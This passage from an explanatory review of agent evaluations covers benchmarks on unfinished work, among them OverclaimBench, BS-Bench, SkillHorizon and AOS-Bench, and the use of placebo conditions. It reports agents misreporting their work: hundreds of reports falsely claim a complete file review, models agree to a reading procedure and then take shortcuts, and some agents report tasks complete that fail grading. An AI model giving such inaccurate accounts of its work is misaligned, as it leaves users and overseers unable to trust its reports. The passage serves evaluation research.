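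Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times as many. Runs that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Users can use an admission to find what needs another look, but it doesn't indicate a more thorough review.

### Requiring and forbidding subagents

One way to test whether the size of the job was the obstacle is to have agents delegate work to subagents. Smyth and colleagues gave six models the same five scenarios, adding an instruction either to delegate substantive portions of the work to subagents or to use none. They ran each combination of model, scenario and instruction 20 times, for 1,200 runs in all, and the agents followed the delegation instruction in every run.

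Requiring subagents raised mean file coverage from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%. The agents also reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which each model touched every file, with the main experiment for comparison.

| Model | Ordinary request | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|---|
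| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 26 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 72 | 94 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 43 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 39 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 25 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 53 | 76 |

Delegation also changes the job, so the gain from it doesn't show that the agents could have read everything and chose not to. In one release check from the main experiment, Claude Fable 5 divided 221 files among six subagents, or about 37 files each. Each subagent began with a nearly empty context and a narrower assignment, and the group could make more tool calls than a single agent usually makes. Dividing the files should increase how much gets read whether a lone agent loses its place among 221 files or stops once it has enough for a one-page brief.

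When the researchers required subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs, because there were fewer incomplete reviews, 195 instead of 342. The incomplete reviews in the two conditions may also differ in kind, because delegation completed many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete.

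The first two columns of the table give better evidence of what a single agent can do. Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT models never used subagents under the ordinary request, so forbidding subagents removed nothing they had been using. Yet when the request added the instruction to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself", their complete runs rose from 120 to 189 out of 400, and Opus 5 alone went from 39 to 72. The files were the same and still had to fit in a single context. The words "all of the work" may have prompted the models to be more thorough.

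This comparison suggests that Opus 5 could often have touched every file in reviews where it did not, although the two sets of runs were separate and a change in the models' services between them could have contributed to the difference. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 show no such gain, but they had used subagents in many of their ordinary runs, and losing the subagents may have cancelled any benefit from the wording.

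### The missing control

OverclaimBench has no condition in which a single agent, without subagents, must write an entry for each file. Such a condition would keep the whole workload in one context and change only what the agent has to produce for each file. It should be compared with the runs that forbade subagents, because the wording of that instruction seems to matter by itself.

The benchmark already lists the lines that appear in only one file, so a program could check the entries against them. Each entry should come from an unpredictable place in its file, because an agent can print the first line of every file with a single command. Even in an ordinary run, GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 proofs but read only 57% of their lines. The entries should go into a separate file so that the brief stays at one page.

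If nearly every run then reached full coverage, dividing the load would no longer be needed to explain the gain from subagents. If coverage did not change, the load would become a more likely cause. An evaluator could also take the batches of files that a delegating agent gave its subagents and give them, one batch at a time, to a single agent in one context. This would keep the narrower assignments without the separate contexts. A gain would suggest that the assignments were responsible, and no gain would suggest that the separate contexts were.

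### Is it sensible to skip files?

A person writing one page about 519 documents would probably not read them all, and an agent that reads selectively may be doing the job well. Smyth and colleagues accept this, so they count a search hit as touching a file. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 did what many engineers would do. It left 15 files unopened, mostly dashboards, web-address records and budgets, and named in its report the areas it had only searched.

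The objection is weaker for the proof review, since nobody can sign off on 240 proofs after checking a few. Even there, partial work can be useful. Claude Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line, stated how many it had read from each group, and identified 113 unread proofs as the main gap, so a user could continue from there.

How well the 67.9% measures under-execution therefore depends on what each request called for, but the paper summarizes the requests instead of printing them. The figure is also not an estimate for everyday work. The researchers developed the scenarios largely by testing them on Claude Opus and used large, nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

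Selective reading does not excuse the 409 reports that falsely claimed a full review, because the prompts asked agents to describe how they had scoped their work, and an agent that had sampled the files could have said so there. In another infrastructure review, Fable 5 reported a full read of about 100 files but had left 22 unopened, including the one with the only planted defect. A false claim doesn't establish that the agent chose to stop, since it may have mistakenly treated the work as finished.

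### An instruction to open files one at a time

Telling the agent exactly how to read the files removes much of the doubt about what the user wants. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied an instruction to open each file individually, without scripts or helper agents. The paper's benchmark, BS-Bench, compares the agent's reply with its log of tool calls.

The main experiment gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 50 files. They could read one file at a time or use a batch tool that dealt with many at once. Each model had ten sessions under each of four framings of the request, 240 in all. The score is the share of files that the agent read individually, in per cent:

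| Model | Default: "check these files" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "Do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 60 | 70 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 62 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The score here measures whether the agent used the requested method, not how many files it covered, because one batch call can process all 50 files. A zero therefore doesn't mean the same thing as an unread file in OverclaimBench.

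All 60 default sessions scored zero, although the models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and took the shortcut in all ten. The interpretation depends on the exact wording of the default request, which Shin gives only as "check these files". If that was the whole request, a batch call broke no instruction. The agreement rate implies that there was a procedure to agree to, but the results under the other framings raise doubts. A deadline should make shortcuts more attractive, yet the deadline framing has the highest average of the four, at about 75%. Possibly the other framings stated the procedure and the default did not.

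This ambiguity matters less for the question of ability. The files and tools stayed the same across the four framings, so each row of the table is a matched comparison. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small 24B each read every file individually under at least one framing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 93%, so these four were able to do all or nearly all of the reading they skipped by default. GPT-4o never exceeded 62% and Llama never exceeded 30%, and the table doesn't show whether they were unable to read more or stopped early.

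Two more experiments help show whether the models were able to read every file. In one, Shin removed the batch tools for three models, and the average score rose from 0% to 74.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reaching 100% and Llama only 24%. This shows that the first two could open the files one by one, but not that they would follow an instruction to do so when a shortcut was available. In the other experiment, a single corrective message during the session fixed the behavior in all 30 default sessions. The shortcut was still available in principle, so this is better evidence that the default behavior did not reflect a limit on ability, but the paper reports only the total and not Llama's result.

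Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards what a model writes without checking what it does. The experiments vary prompts and tools, and a small pilot retrained two models on good examples, but none varies the reward. The support comes from differences between tasks, since models complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision and 4% of the time when they had to mask personal data before analysing it. That fits the explanation, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Recording reasons adds text to work already in progress, while masking has to be finished before the analysis starts.

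Shin also argues that nobody can detect the shortcut from the agent's text alone. Nine people judged sessions from only the text, and their majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant ones. Shin's mathematical argument for this assumes that the part of the agent's behavior that can't be predicted from its text is independent of that text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Models that judged the same texts were right 40–53% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three categories. The text therefore seems to carry some information, though much less than the log.

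Shin's claim that no earlier benchmark checked whether agents followed a user's procedure is too strong. *OctoBench*, which appeared in January 2026, four months before Shin's paper, had already recorded coding agents' full actions and compared them with a checklist of rules.

In the BS-Bench task closest to the control missing from OverclaimBench, the agent must read a file and report its findings before going on to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 read all of the files individually, Gemini 2.5 Flash read 90%, Mistral Small 24B read 86%, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini read about half, and Llama still read none. Requiring a report for each file can evidently change how an agent works through them. But the reports, like the invoice form, also give the agent a record of its progress, and Shin has no condition that provides this record without requiring reports.

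## Do agents stop early as the workload grows?

Each folder in OverclaimBench has a fixed size, so the benchmark can't show whether agents leave more undone when there is more to do. A test of that would need the same kind of job in several sizes, and evidence that an agent could finish each job. *SkillHorizon* comes closest to such a test. Its 1,050 tasks simulate work in seven business settings, including finance, logistics and document publishing, and five models attempted every task.

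Each task has a set of local goals, such as a published page or a confirmed booking, and further requirements for the delivery as a whole. A program checks both when the run ends. Local-goal completion is the share of local goals the agent met. It is stricter than coverage because a page counts only if it passes the checks.

### Measuring the size of a job

Before any model attempts a task, a rule-based program carries it out with the same public tools that the agents will have. The researchers keep the task only if the program's finished work passes every check, which shows that the job is possible. The record of this reference run also gives the task's workload:

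*L*ref = Σ [Tokens(*a*ᵢ) + Tokens(*o*ᵢ)], summed from *i* = 1 to *R*

Here *R* is the number of tool calls in the reference run, *a*ᵢ is the text of call *i*, and *o*ᵢ is its result. Repeated queries count every time, but instructions and reasoning don't count. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of 210 tasks each, named after their upper limits of 64K, 128K, 256K, 512K and 1M tokens. A task in the 1M band may therefore have a reference workload of little more than 524,000 tokens.

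The reference run also sets the agent's allowance of tool calls, *B*:

*B* = *R* + ⌈0.5 × *A*⌉

*A* is the number of reference calls that carry out business operations rather than lookups, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the reference program made 1,000 calls and 600 of them were business operations, the agent may make 1,300. The extra calls leave room for mistakes and detours. They were usually enough, since each model's median successful run used 8–12% more calls than the reference program. Only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed by using up the allowance.

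Grok 4.6's results are evidence that a language model can also do the work in part of the benchmark. It completed all 150 document tasks and finished a logistics job of 256 bookings in 3,571 calls, 170 of which returned errors. But no model completed any research or manufacturing task in the 1M band.

### Unfinished work and unused calls

Averaged over the five models, local-goal completion fell from 90.4% in the 64K band to 46.8% in the 1M band. The models differed widely:

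| Model | Local goals met, 64K | Local goals met, 1M | Whole tasks completed, 64K | Whole tasks completed, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |

To end a run, an agent must submit a final answer, then submit again when the harness prompts it to confirm. Among the final answers that failed the checks, the researchers counted those submitted with less than 25% of local goals done and more than half the allowance unused.

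| Band | Failed final answers with both measurements | Under 25% done, over half the calls unused | Share of those answers | Share of all 1,050 runs in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 206 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 406 | 21 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 256K | 518 | 79 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 609 | 191 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 706 | 381 | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The last column is more useful to someone about to give an agent a job of a certain size, because the 54.0% leaves out runs that succeeded. The pattern doesn't depend much on the cut-off. In the 1M band, 58.9% of failed answers meet a threshold of 40% of the allowance unused, and 47.5% meet a threshold of 60%. The pattern also doesn't come from just one or two models. Gemini and GPT account for 244 of the 381 cases in the 1M band, and the other three models account for 137, out of their 335 failed answers.

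These percentages could rise even if agents did the same amount of work at every size. An agent that always stopped after ten pages would finish a ten-page job but only an eighth of an 80-page one. In six of the seven settings, agents met more goals in the 1M band than in the 64K band, but the number required grew faster. Most of this evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that agents' work grows more slowly than the job, not that they stop sooner on larger jobs.

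Gemini's logistics results fit the stronger claim. It completed about 15 of 16 bookings in the 64K band, roughly 34 to 40 of 60 to 70 in the 256K band, and about one of 224 to 320 in the 1M band. A fixed limit on how many bookings Gemini can handle would not explain the fall to about one. But the largest jobs have longer routes, with eight legs instead of four or five, so each booking may also have been harder.

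### What can look like giving up

If an agent ends its run with half its calls unused, the call limit did not stop it. The harness counts calls independently of anything the model writes. But the count doesn't show whether the model could still keep track of the job. An agent that can't tell which pages it has finished may treat the work as done, or find no sensible next step, and submit its answer with hundreds of calls left. The call count would look the same if the agent could have continued but stopped anyway.

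Agents that lose track of their work don't always have shorter runs. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the agent's history failed, leaving only a short fragment. The agents repeated work they had already completed, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. If the agents in *SkillHorizon* had lost track in the same way, we would expect long, repetitive runs. This is modest evidence against loss of track as an explanation for the *SkillHorizon* results, because it comes from one campaign with unusually severe memory loss.

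*SkillHorizon* also measured the effect of compaction, in which the harness replaces older messages with a summary once the input reaches about 200,000 tokens. When compaction had removed an earlier result that a step needed, agents passed the step on their first attempt 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the result was still in view. After further attempts, the rates rose to 89.8% and 91.8%. Missing history therefore led to extra attempts more often than to final failure. However, the comparison covers only steps that agents attempted, and an agent that has lost track may never attempt the next one.

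Runs with at least one compaction met 71.3% of local goals, compared with 37.0% for runs without any. An agent that stops early never reaches the point where compaction begins, so this difference does not show that compaction helps. The researchers note this and draw no causal conclusion.

BABA-Bench controls more directly for a missing record. After every action, its harness rebuilds a file of the facts the agent has found, the results of its actions and the number of actions left, and shows it to the agent. Vasudevan and colleagues designed it this way to test planning rather than memory. Most incomplete runs still ended because the agent declared the case finished, so forgetting past actions is a poor explanation. However, the file does not list the outcomes still required, so an agent could know everything it had done and still misjudge what remained.

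Another difficulty in *SkillHorizon* is that longer tasks also have longer chains of dependent steps. In the document tasks, the depth of the chain is the number of pages divided by three, rounded up, so it rises from 2–4 for the smallest jobs to 18–35 for the largest. In the finance tasks, a stage can close only after the one before it, and the number of stages rises from 4 to 24. One early mistake can block everything that follows, and the agent may then end with few goals met and most of its calls unused because it can't find a useful call to make.

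Both persistent failure and abandonment became more common with length. In the 64K band, agents rechecked 5.8% of failed goals without passing them, and never rechecked another 5.4%. In the 1M band, these figures were 15.8% and 10.1%. A longer chain gives an agent more chances to get stuck, lose its place or stop early, so the trend across bands doesn't distinguish between these causes. A matched control would keep all the pages but remove the links between them. If agents still stopped after a small part of the job, blocked steps couldn't explain it.

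### Eleven pages out of 81

In one document task from the 1M band, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 pages and used 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls before submitting a final answer. When asked whether it was sure, it submitted again without making another call.

This run rules out more explanations than the averages do. The harness had not compacted any of the agent's history. The input was still below the 200,000 tokens that trigger compaction, and the harness accepts up to 480,000. If later pages needed no more calls than earlier ones, about 16 each, all 81 pages would have taken around 1,270 calls, well within the allowance. Grok completed every document task in the same band, including this one.

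The eleven pages GPT completed before ending the large task are also more than any of the smallest document tasks requires, since those have 6 to 10. GPT may have misjudged what remained, got stuck on a page that others depended on, or stopped although it could have continued. The prompt told agents to complete the project but let them stop early if they stated what was unfinished and why. An evaluator should therefore check the agent's stated reason against the log. For example, if the agent wrote that page 12 was blocked, the log should contain a rejected attempt at page 12.

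### What changes with the harness

The researchers also reran 50 finance tasks, ten from each band, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The allowances and requested reasoning effort stayed the same. GPT completed 42 tasks, compared with 9 in the main harness, and its unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to 8.

GPT was therefore capable of far more on these tasks than the main experiment suggested. The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because the rerun changed the tool interface, the route to the model provider and the handling of long histories at the same time. The finance tasks are also a poor test of early stopping. In the main experiment, GPT met between 85.8% and 93.7% of local goals in every band of these tasks, yet completed none of the 1M tasks. Few of those failed runs can have ended with most of the work untouched, so the gain in Codex probably came mainly from finishing and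 delivering work that was already mostly done. Rerunning the document tasks, where GPT met only 40.6% of goals in the 1M band, would be a better test of early stopping.

Other comparisons suggest that the harness matters a lot in some settings and little in others. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and harness, and linked much of the variation to how a harness returns errors, resumes interrupted work and decides that a task is finished. The combinations also differed in settings and budgets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any of these features. On the coding tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three harnesses explained 0.3% of the variation in success, while the task explained 32%. Agents that failed on those tasks typically kept working, and the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful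 one.

Sometimes the harness ends the run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared two rules for closing a session. Under the first, the harness closed the session if a required progress report was missing; 22.7% of sessions reached a dead end, and task success was 40.8%. The second relied on the absence of a tool call; no sessions reached a dead end, and task success was 53.8%. The 13-point difference can't be attributed to the rule alone, because the reporting instructions also differed and two deployments accounted for 110 of the 131 dead ends. Still, an evaluator who counted those dead ends as agents giving up would be attributing the harness's behavior to the model.

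A harness can also compensate for a particular model's tendency to stop early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, a behavior sometimes called "context anxiety". Compaction was not enough to prevent it, so Anthropic used resets, in which a new agent starts with a clean context and a handoff document. Anthropic now cites the early stopping as an example of how assumptions about a model can go out of date as models improve.

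On puzzles such as finding a shortest path, *Lost in Context* (2026) found lower accuracy and shorter outputs when a model's written reasoning contained signs of context anxiety. Harder puzzles might produce both the signs and the errors, so this association doesn't establish that one causes the other. The run that ended at page 11 is not an obvious case of context anxiety, since its context was less than half full.

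### Keeping the agent going

If early stopping were the only obstacle, an agent that kept going should complete more tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested this with a web agent trained on short exercises of one or two basic steps. The training made the agent end whole tasks early, and its median run on new tasks fell from 18 steps to 9. The researchers then trained it on the same exercises without the final action that marks an exercise as done. Its median run used all 40 permitted actions, but it succeeded on 34.4% of tasks, compared with 39.2% for the version that stopped early, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another agent in the study, MiniWebAgent, succeeded on 58.1% of the same tasks.

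An agent without examples of finishing may also be worse at giving a final answer, and this one was. But on tasks that needed no answer, the two versions did about equally well, at 39.8% and 41.5%. The agent apparently couldn't combine basic steps into a whole task, however many actions it took. Evaluators should therefore be careful about treating unused calls as work the agent could have done.

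On the same benchmark, some models may run out of budget while others stop early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asks agents to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts within a budget of 5 million tokens. When the researchers lifted the limit for runs that had exhausted it, some agents improved substantially. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, often marked the task as complete early, with budget left, so a larger budget would not have changed those runs.

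### The same tasks alone and in a stream

An agent can also leave most of a job undone while working until the last minute. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with AOS-Bench, which compares how agents handle the same computing tasks one at a time and as a stream. In the stream condition, new tasks arrive while the agent works. The agent can see every task that has arrived, claims the ones it takes on, and may run several at once or pass them to subagents. All of this work shares four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory.

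The researchers tested five pairings of a model with a harness. On workloads of 20 tasks, every pairing scored 13.0 to 22.7 percentage points lower in the stream than on the same tasks alone. A separate case study used 30 tasks and repeated the stream three times, giving 90 task instances per model. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each solved 63.6% of the tasks when given each task alone. In the stream, GLM-5.3 completed 11 of the 90 instances and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 5.

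These counts come from the agents' own reports. Every model reported some tasks as complete, but one of the five scored 0.0% in the stream when the graders checked the work. The record of which tasks the agents claimed doesn't depend on those reports. GLM never claimed 76 of the instances, and DeepSeek never claimed 82. Both held only one task at a time and were still working when the six-hour limit ended each run.

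GLM's 11 of 90 is about 12%, and GPT's 11 of 81 pages in *SkillHorizon* is about 14%. The rates are similar, but GPT stopped with 90% of its calls left, while GLM ran out of time. A request to keep going might have helped GPT, whereas GLM needed to run tasks in parallel or spend less time on each.

The logs show that GLM claimed only 5 to 10 tasks in six of its 15 runs on the 20-task workloads, and worked on one or two at a time. Four of these six runs lasted more than 3.7 of the four available hours. In each of the six, GLM issued 145 to 281 shell commands but used the tool for taking on tasks only 12 to 17 times. GLM also took more steps than any other model across all systems and conditions, so the number of actions is a poor predictor of how much of a workload an agent will finish.

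Working on few tasks at once doesn't always lead to low completion. In the 30-task study, GPT-5.6-sol completed 74 of 90 instances without ever working on more than two at once, because it is faster than GLM. When run individually, the 20 tasks of a larger workload took GPT an average total of 246 minutes and GLM 722, while the stream allowed 240.

Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three repeats of the same stream. In the repeat where it completed six, it held one task at a time. The other two repeats show that it could complete the whole workload under these conditions, which the six-task run alone would not have shown. GLM also varied, claiming 20, 8 and 8 tasks in three repeats of one 20-task workload. DeepSeek did not claim all 20 tasks in any of its 15 runs, so its early stopping looks more like a consistent behavior.

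### What the single runs leave unmatched

The single runs show that GLM and DeepSeek could solve many of the tasks they never claimed, but not that either model could have done so in the time available. An agent working on a single task had up to 90 minutes, or up to 45 hours for 30 tasks. The 30-task stream allowed six hours, or 12 minutes per task for an agent that took them in turn.

In a single run, the agent received only the task, while in the stream it also received tools for claiming tasks and instructions to complete as many as possible, as fast as possible. Concurrent tasks in the stream competed for processors and memory, which a single task had to itself. If a stream run exceeded the memory limit, anything the agent completed afterwards scored zero.

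Shared files changed some of the tasks. Three tasks each require the agent to write its answer to the same file, and five of the 10-task workloads contain two of them. The graders check the file after the stream has ended, when it can hold only one answer. The two tasks never both passed in 75 runs, although each passes when an agent does it alone. Files from other tasks may have helped with one programming task, on which all five models scored zero when they did it alone but earned between 13% and 40% of the credit in the stream.

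In a better-matched comparison from the same study, Zhu and colleagues ran GLM under four policies that changed only how tasks started, with the same tasks, arrival times and resource limits. GLM managed the stream itself, managed it with extra written guidance, or worked under a driver program that allowed either one or two unfinished tasks at a time. On the 20-task workloads, GLM's success rate was 44.4% when it managed the stream itself and 28.6% when the driver allowed one task at a time. With two at a time, it was about 43%, so a simple fixed rule did nearly as well as the agent's own management. The guidance raised the share of tasks GLM claimed from 75.9% to 86.1% but lowered its success rate to 39.2%.

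The researchers also extended the limit for the one-at-a-time policy from four hours to ten. At the speed of its single runs, GLM should have gotten through more than 80% of the tasks in that time. The extra time closed only 26% of the gap between its success rate under this policy and its success rate in the runs it managed itself, or about four percentage points. Even when an agent is visibly short of time, an evaluator has to extend the limit and rerun the job before attributing the whole gap to time.

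## What does a placebo condition rule out?

Giving an agent more time changes one setting, but many other remedies for unfinished work add text for the model to read, such as a reminder, a set of instructions or a warning about a faulty tool. If coverage then rises, the cause may be the content of that text, or it may be the longer input, the changed layout or the point in the run when the text was added. A placebo condition makes the same changes to length, layout and timing without the content.

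### From medicine to models

In a drug trial, some patients take the drug and others take a pill that looks the same but contains no drug. Patients in both groups get attention from doctors and expect to improve, and some in each group would have recovered anyway. A difference between the groups is therefore evidence that the drug itself works.

A placebo condition mainly controls for the amount, format, position and timing of added text. Any text in a model's context can change its output, even if irrelevant, so a placebo can have an effect without involving expectation. Unlike doctors, evaluators can start the same model on the same task from the same point under every condition. But their placebos are harder to disguise than a pill, because the model reads the text, which may be plainly irrelevant.

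A full comparison has a condition with nothing added, one with the placebo and one with the real content. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) requires the real content to beat first no treatment and then the placebo. If it beats no treatment but not the placebo, İşcan attributes the gain to form.

İşcan applied the rule to small coding models that retried programs they had got wrong. The models had four attempts at each of 40 hard tasks. They passed the visible tests on 10 tasks when the prompt included patterns learned from earlier errors, and on 12 when a placebo prompt had the same format but no relevant content. İşcan doesn't claim that the two prompts are equivalent, and a gap of two tasks is no reason to prefer the placebo, but the result doesn't show that the error patterns helped.

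The condition with nothing added matters because a placebo can do as well as a treatment that does not work. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave two models written explanations meant to help them judge cases. Their accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo, and the differences were not significant. Without the first figure, a reader might suppose that any explanation helps.

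Placebos also differ in what they imitate. Placebo tasks imitate a whole job, while placebo text and placebo timing imitate an aid. Placebo text keeps the aid's length, format and position but drops its relevant content. Placebo timing keeps the aid's full text but moves it to a moment when it has no special relevance.

### Copying numbers from 120 invoices

In the invented invoice example, the model processed 70 of 120 invoices after an ordinary request (condition B) and 117 when it had to fill in a row for each one (condition C). Condition D is a placebo task in which the model gets the same 120 files, tools and allowance but only has to copy the number printed on each invoice.

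Suppose the model processes 118 files in condition D. It can therefore process nearly all the files in one run, so neither the number of files nor a broken tool is enough to explain why it stopped at 70 in condition B. Something about the checking contributed to the early stop. The comparisons may fill up the context, or the model may complete less of a task when each item takes more work. The result in condition D is consistent with both explanations.

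Suppose instead that the model processes 72 files. It falls short by about as much as before, even though each file needs almost no work, so the shortfall can be explained without the checking. The model may have read both requests as asking for a sample, or it may lose its place after about 70 files. A fixed file limit is unlikely, because the model got through 117 in condition C. Similar totals can still have different causes, so the evaluator should compare how the runs ended.

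Copying a number in condition D takes one tool call, but checking takes two, so the evaluator should have the agent open the purchase orders as well. An agent with a command line could also extract every number with a single search, and a result of 118 would then show only that the search worked.

A less obvious problem is that the copied numbers give the model a running record of its progress, as the form did in condition C. The evaluator could reduce this problem by asking only for the invoice numbers that end in 7. The model would still have to look at every invoice, but its list would show much less precisely how far it had got.

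*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* used placebo tasks with real models. It measured the longest sequence of identical items that a model usually counts correctly, then put a second task before the sequence and asked for both answers to see whether the extra work lowered this limit. The real second tasks involved following a chain of words that point to one another, or applying a rule to a row or grid of digits.

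One placebo task was a grid with its answer printed in the prompt, and the other was an encyclopedic passage with a multiple-choice question about a fact in the passage. Both required the model to read extra text and give a second answer, with little work in between. The table shows the average counting limit over five measurements as a share of the model's limit when it only counted.

| Task placed before the items | gemini-3.7-flash | claude-sonnet-5 |
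|---|---|---|
| Placebo: grid with its answer printed | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Placebo: passage with a question | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Chain of words | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Rule applied to a row | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Rule applied to a grid | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude's limit fell by a third when it had to follow the chain, much more than under either placebo, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the loss. It is less clear that the grid rule itself lowered Gemini's limit. The limit fell from 1.00 to 0.91 with the placebo grid and to 0.81 with the grid rule, but the difference between the two grids was not significant.

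The placebos had larger effects on some of the open-weight models that the experimenters ran on their own computers. The reading control cut gemma-4-26b-a4b-it's limit to 0.78 of its solo value. The two placebos cut qwen3.6-35b-a3b's limit to 0.56 and 0.52 of its solo value. Under the same placebos, gpt-oss-20b counted further than it did alone, reaching 1.32 and 1.08 times its solo limit.

The experimenters drew no conclusion about second tasks from these runs because the models solved the real rule and grid tasks at most 7% of the time, so they were hardly doing the extra work. The placebo results are still useful because all three models answered the placebo tasks correctly. Extra text with an easy question was enough to nearly halve Qwen's limit. Without the placebos, an evaluator could have attributed that whole loss to the effort of a second task.

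### Vocabulary notes about the wrong words

Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, used placebo text to check one of their own apparent successes. They had trained a small French-only model for BabyLM, a challenge that limits training text to 100 million words. To help the model answer English test questions, they put a list of French–English word pairs before each one. Scores on three tests seemed to rise by 5 to 9 points.

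Part of that gain came from a format mismatch. Questions with word pairs had a French answer template, while those without had an English one. When the researchers used the French template for all questions, relevant word pairs raised average accuracy by 2.33 points over no pairs. Random pairs, unrelated to the question, raised it by 2.60 points, and pairs that matched each English word with itself raised it by 1.60.

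The placebo list of random pairs still contains translations, though of the wrong words, while the placebo list of identical pairs contains none. The identical pairs produced about two thirds of the gain from relevant pairs, so most of the gain did not require knowing what the words meant. Wasserman and Beauchemin conclude that the content of the lists was irrelevant and that the small gain came from the structure of the prompt.

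That conclusion is sound for this model, but it may not generalize. The model has only 125 million parameters and had never been trained on English, so it may have been unable to use a glossary that would help a larger model. It scored exactly 54.0% on one of the three tests in all four conditions, so any differences in the average come from the other two. The researchers ran the comparison after seeing the original gain. They also report that two models built from nominally the same recipe differed by 4.9 points on the same kind of test, so another training run might have given a different pattern.

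A tie between placebo and treatment can mean that the content is useless or that the test could not show its use. *SkillCenter* (2026) checks for the second possibility. It compared models given three skills (written instructions for a kind of task) retrieved by keyword search with models given three irrelevant skills of the same length. The retrieved skills never did better than the irrelevant ones. In a separate test, models received the one skill that each task needed, and it made a decisive difference where the model lacked the knowledge. Skills can therefore help, and the tie may reflect poor retrieval or tasks that the models already knew how to do.

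### Checking that a placebo is inert

A placebo should leave out the active content without adding a new influence. The simplest check is to compare it with no treatment. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this comparison.

Farmanfarmaian gave a 4-billion-parameter model a competition mathematics problem and four earlier attempts to solve it. When all four attempts were wrong, the model answered correctly 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when it saw only the problem. To test whether the attempts hurt accuracy because they were about the same problem, Farmanfarmaian replaced them with solutions to other problems, matched for length.

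This placebo lowered accuracy by 16.4 points compared with solving the problem afresh. The wrong attempts at the right problem scored 4.5 points above the placebo (95% interval −1.8 to 11.8), so they still lowered accuracy by about 12 points compared with solving it afresh. An evaluator who had compared them only with the placebo might have called them harmless or slightly helpful.

The placebo may have been harmful because the model copied answers from it. Of the model's 192 wrong answers in the placebo condition, 104 matched an answer in one of the off-topic solutions. Since those answers belonged to other problems, so many matches are unlikely to be chance. An evaluator should therefore check a model's output for material from the placebo. In the invoice job, a placebo document that contained sample totals could lead the model to report those totals.

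*Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a mathematics question, because a model is less likely to mistake such obviously irrelevant text for part of the problem. This filler controls for length but not for the format of a worked solution. A placebo that looks more like a real worked solution matches its format better but is also more likely to mislead the model. It is safer to try more than one placebo, as with fillers for length.

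An evaluator also has to compare the placebo with no treatment on the outcome under study. For a study of unfinished work, this means comparing coverage as well as accuracy, because added text can accompany a large drop in effort. Farmanfarmaian's model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens when shown four wrong attempts, compared with 8,310 when it solved the problem afresh. The attempts contained answers the model could adopt, so the added length may not have caused the drop.

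A placebo can also fail because it contains some of the treatment. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) discusses such a case in research on whether scientists publish more after they start using language models. The placebos labelled authors as users by unrelated keywords or at random, but these rules tended to select productive authors, and authors classed as real users were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common in the placebo group as they should have been. If using language models does raise output, part of that rise will appear in the placebo group too, so similar placebo and treatment results are not evidence that the treatment has no effect.

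### A warning that arrives one result late

It is sometimes hard to identify the active part of a treatment until after the experiment. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested warnings about tool results that arrive in the normal format but are wrong, such as a negative price. A program compares each result with patterns from sound runs and attaches a warning when the result breaks a pattern. Across four models, these warnings raised the number of completed tasks from 35 to 90 out of 320.

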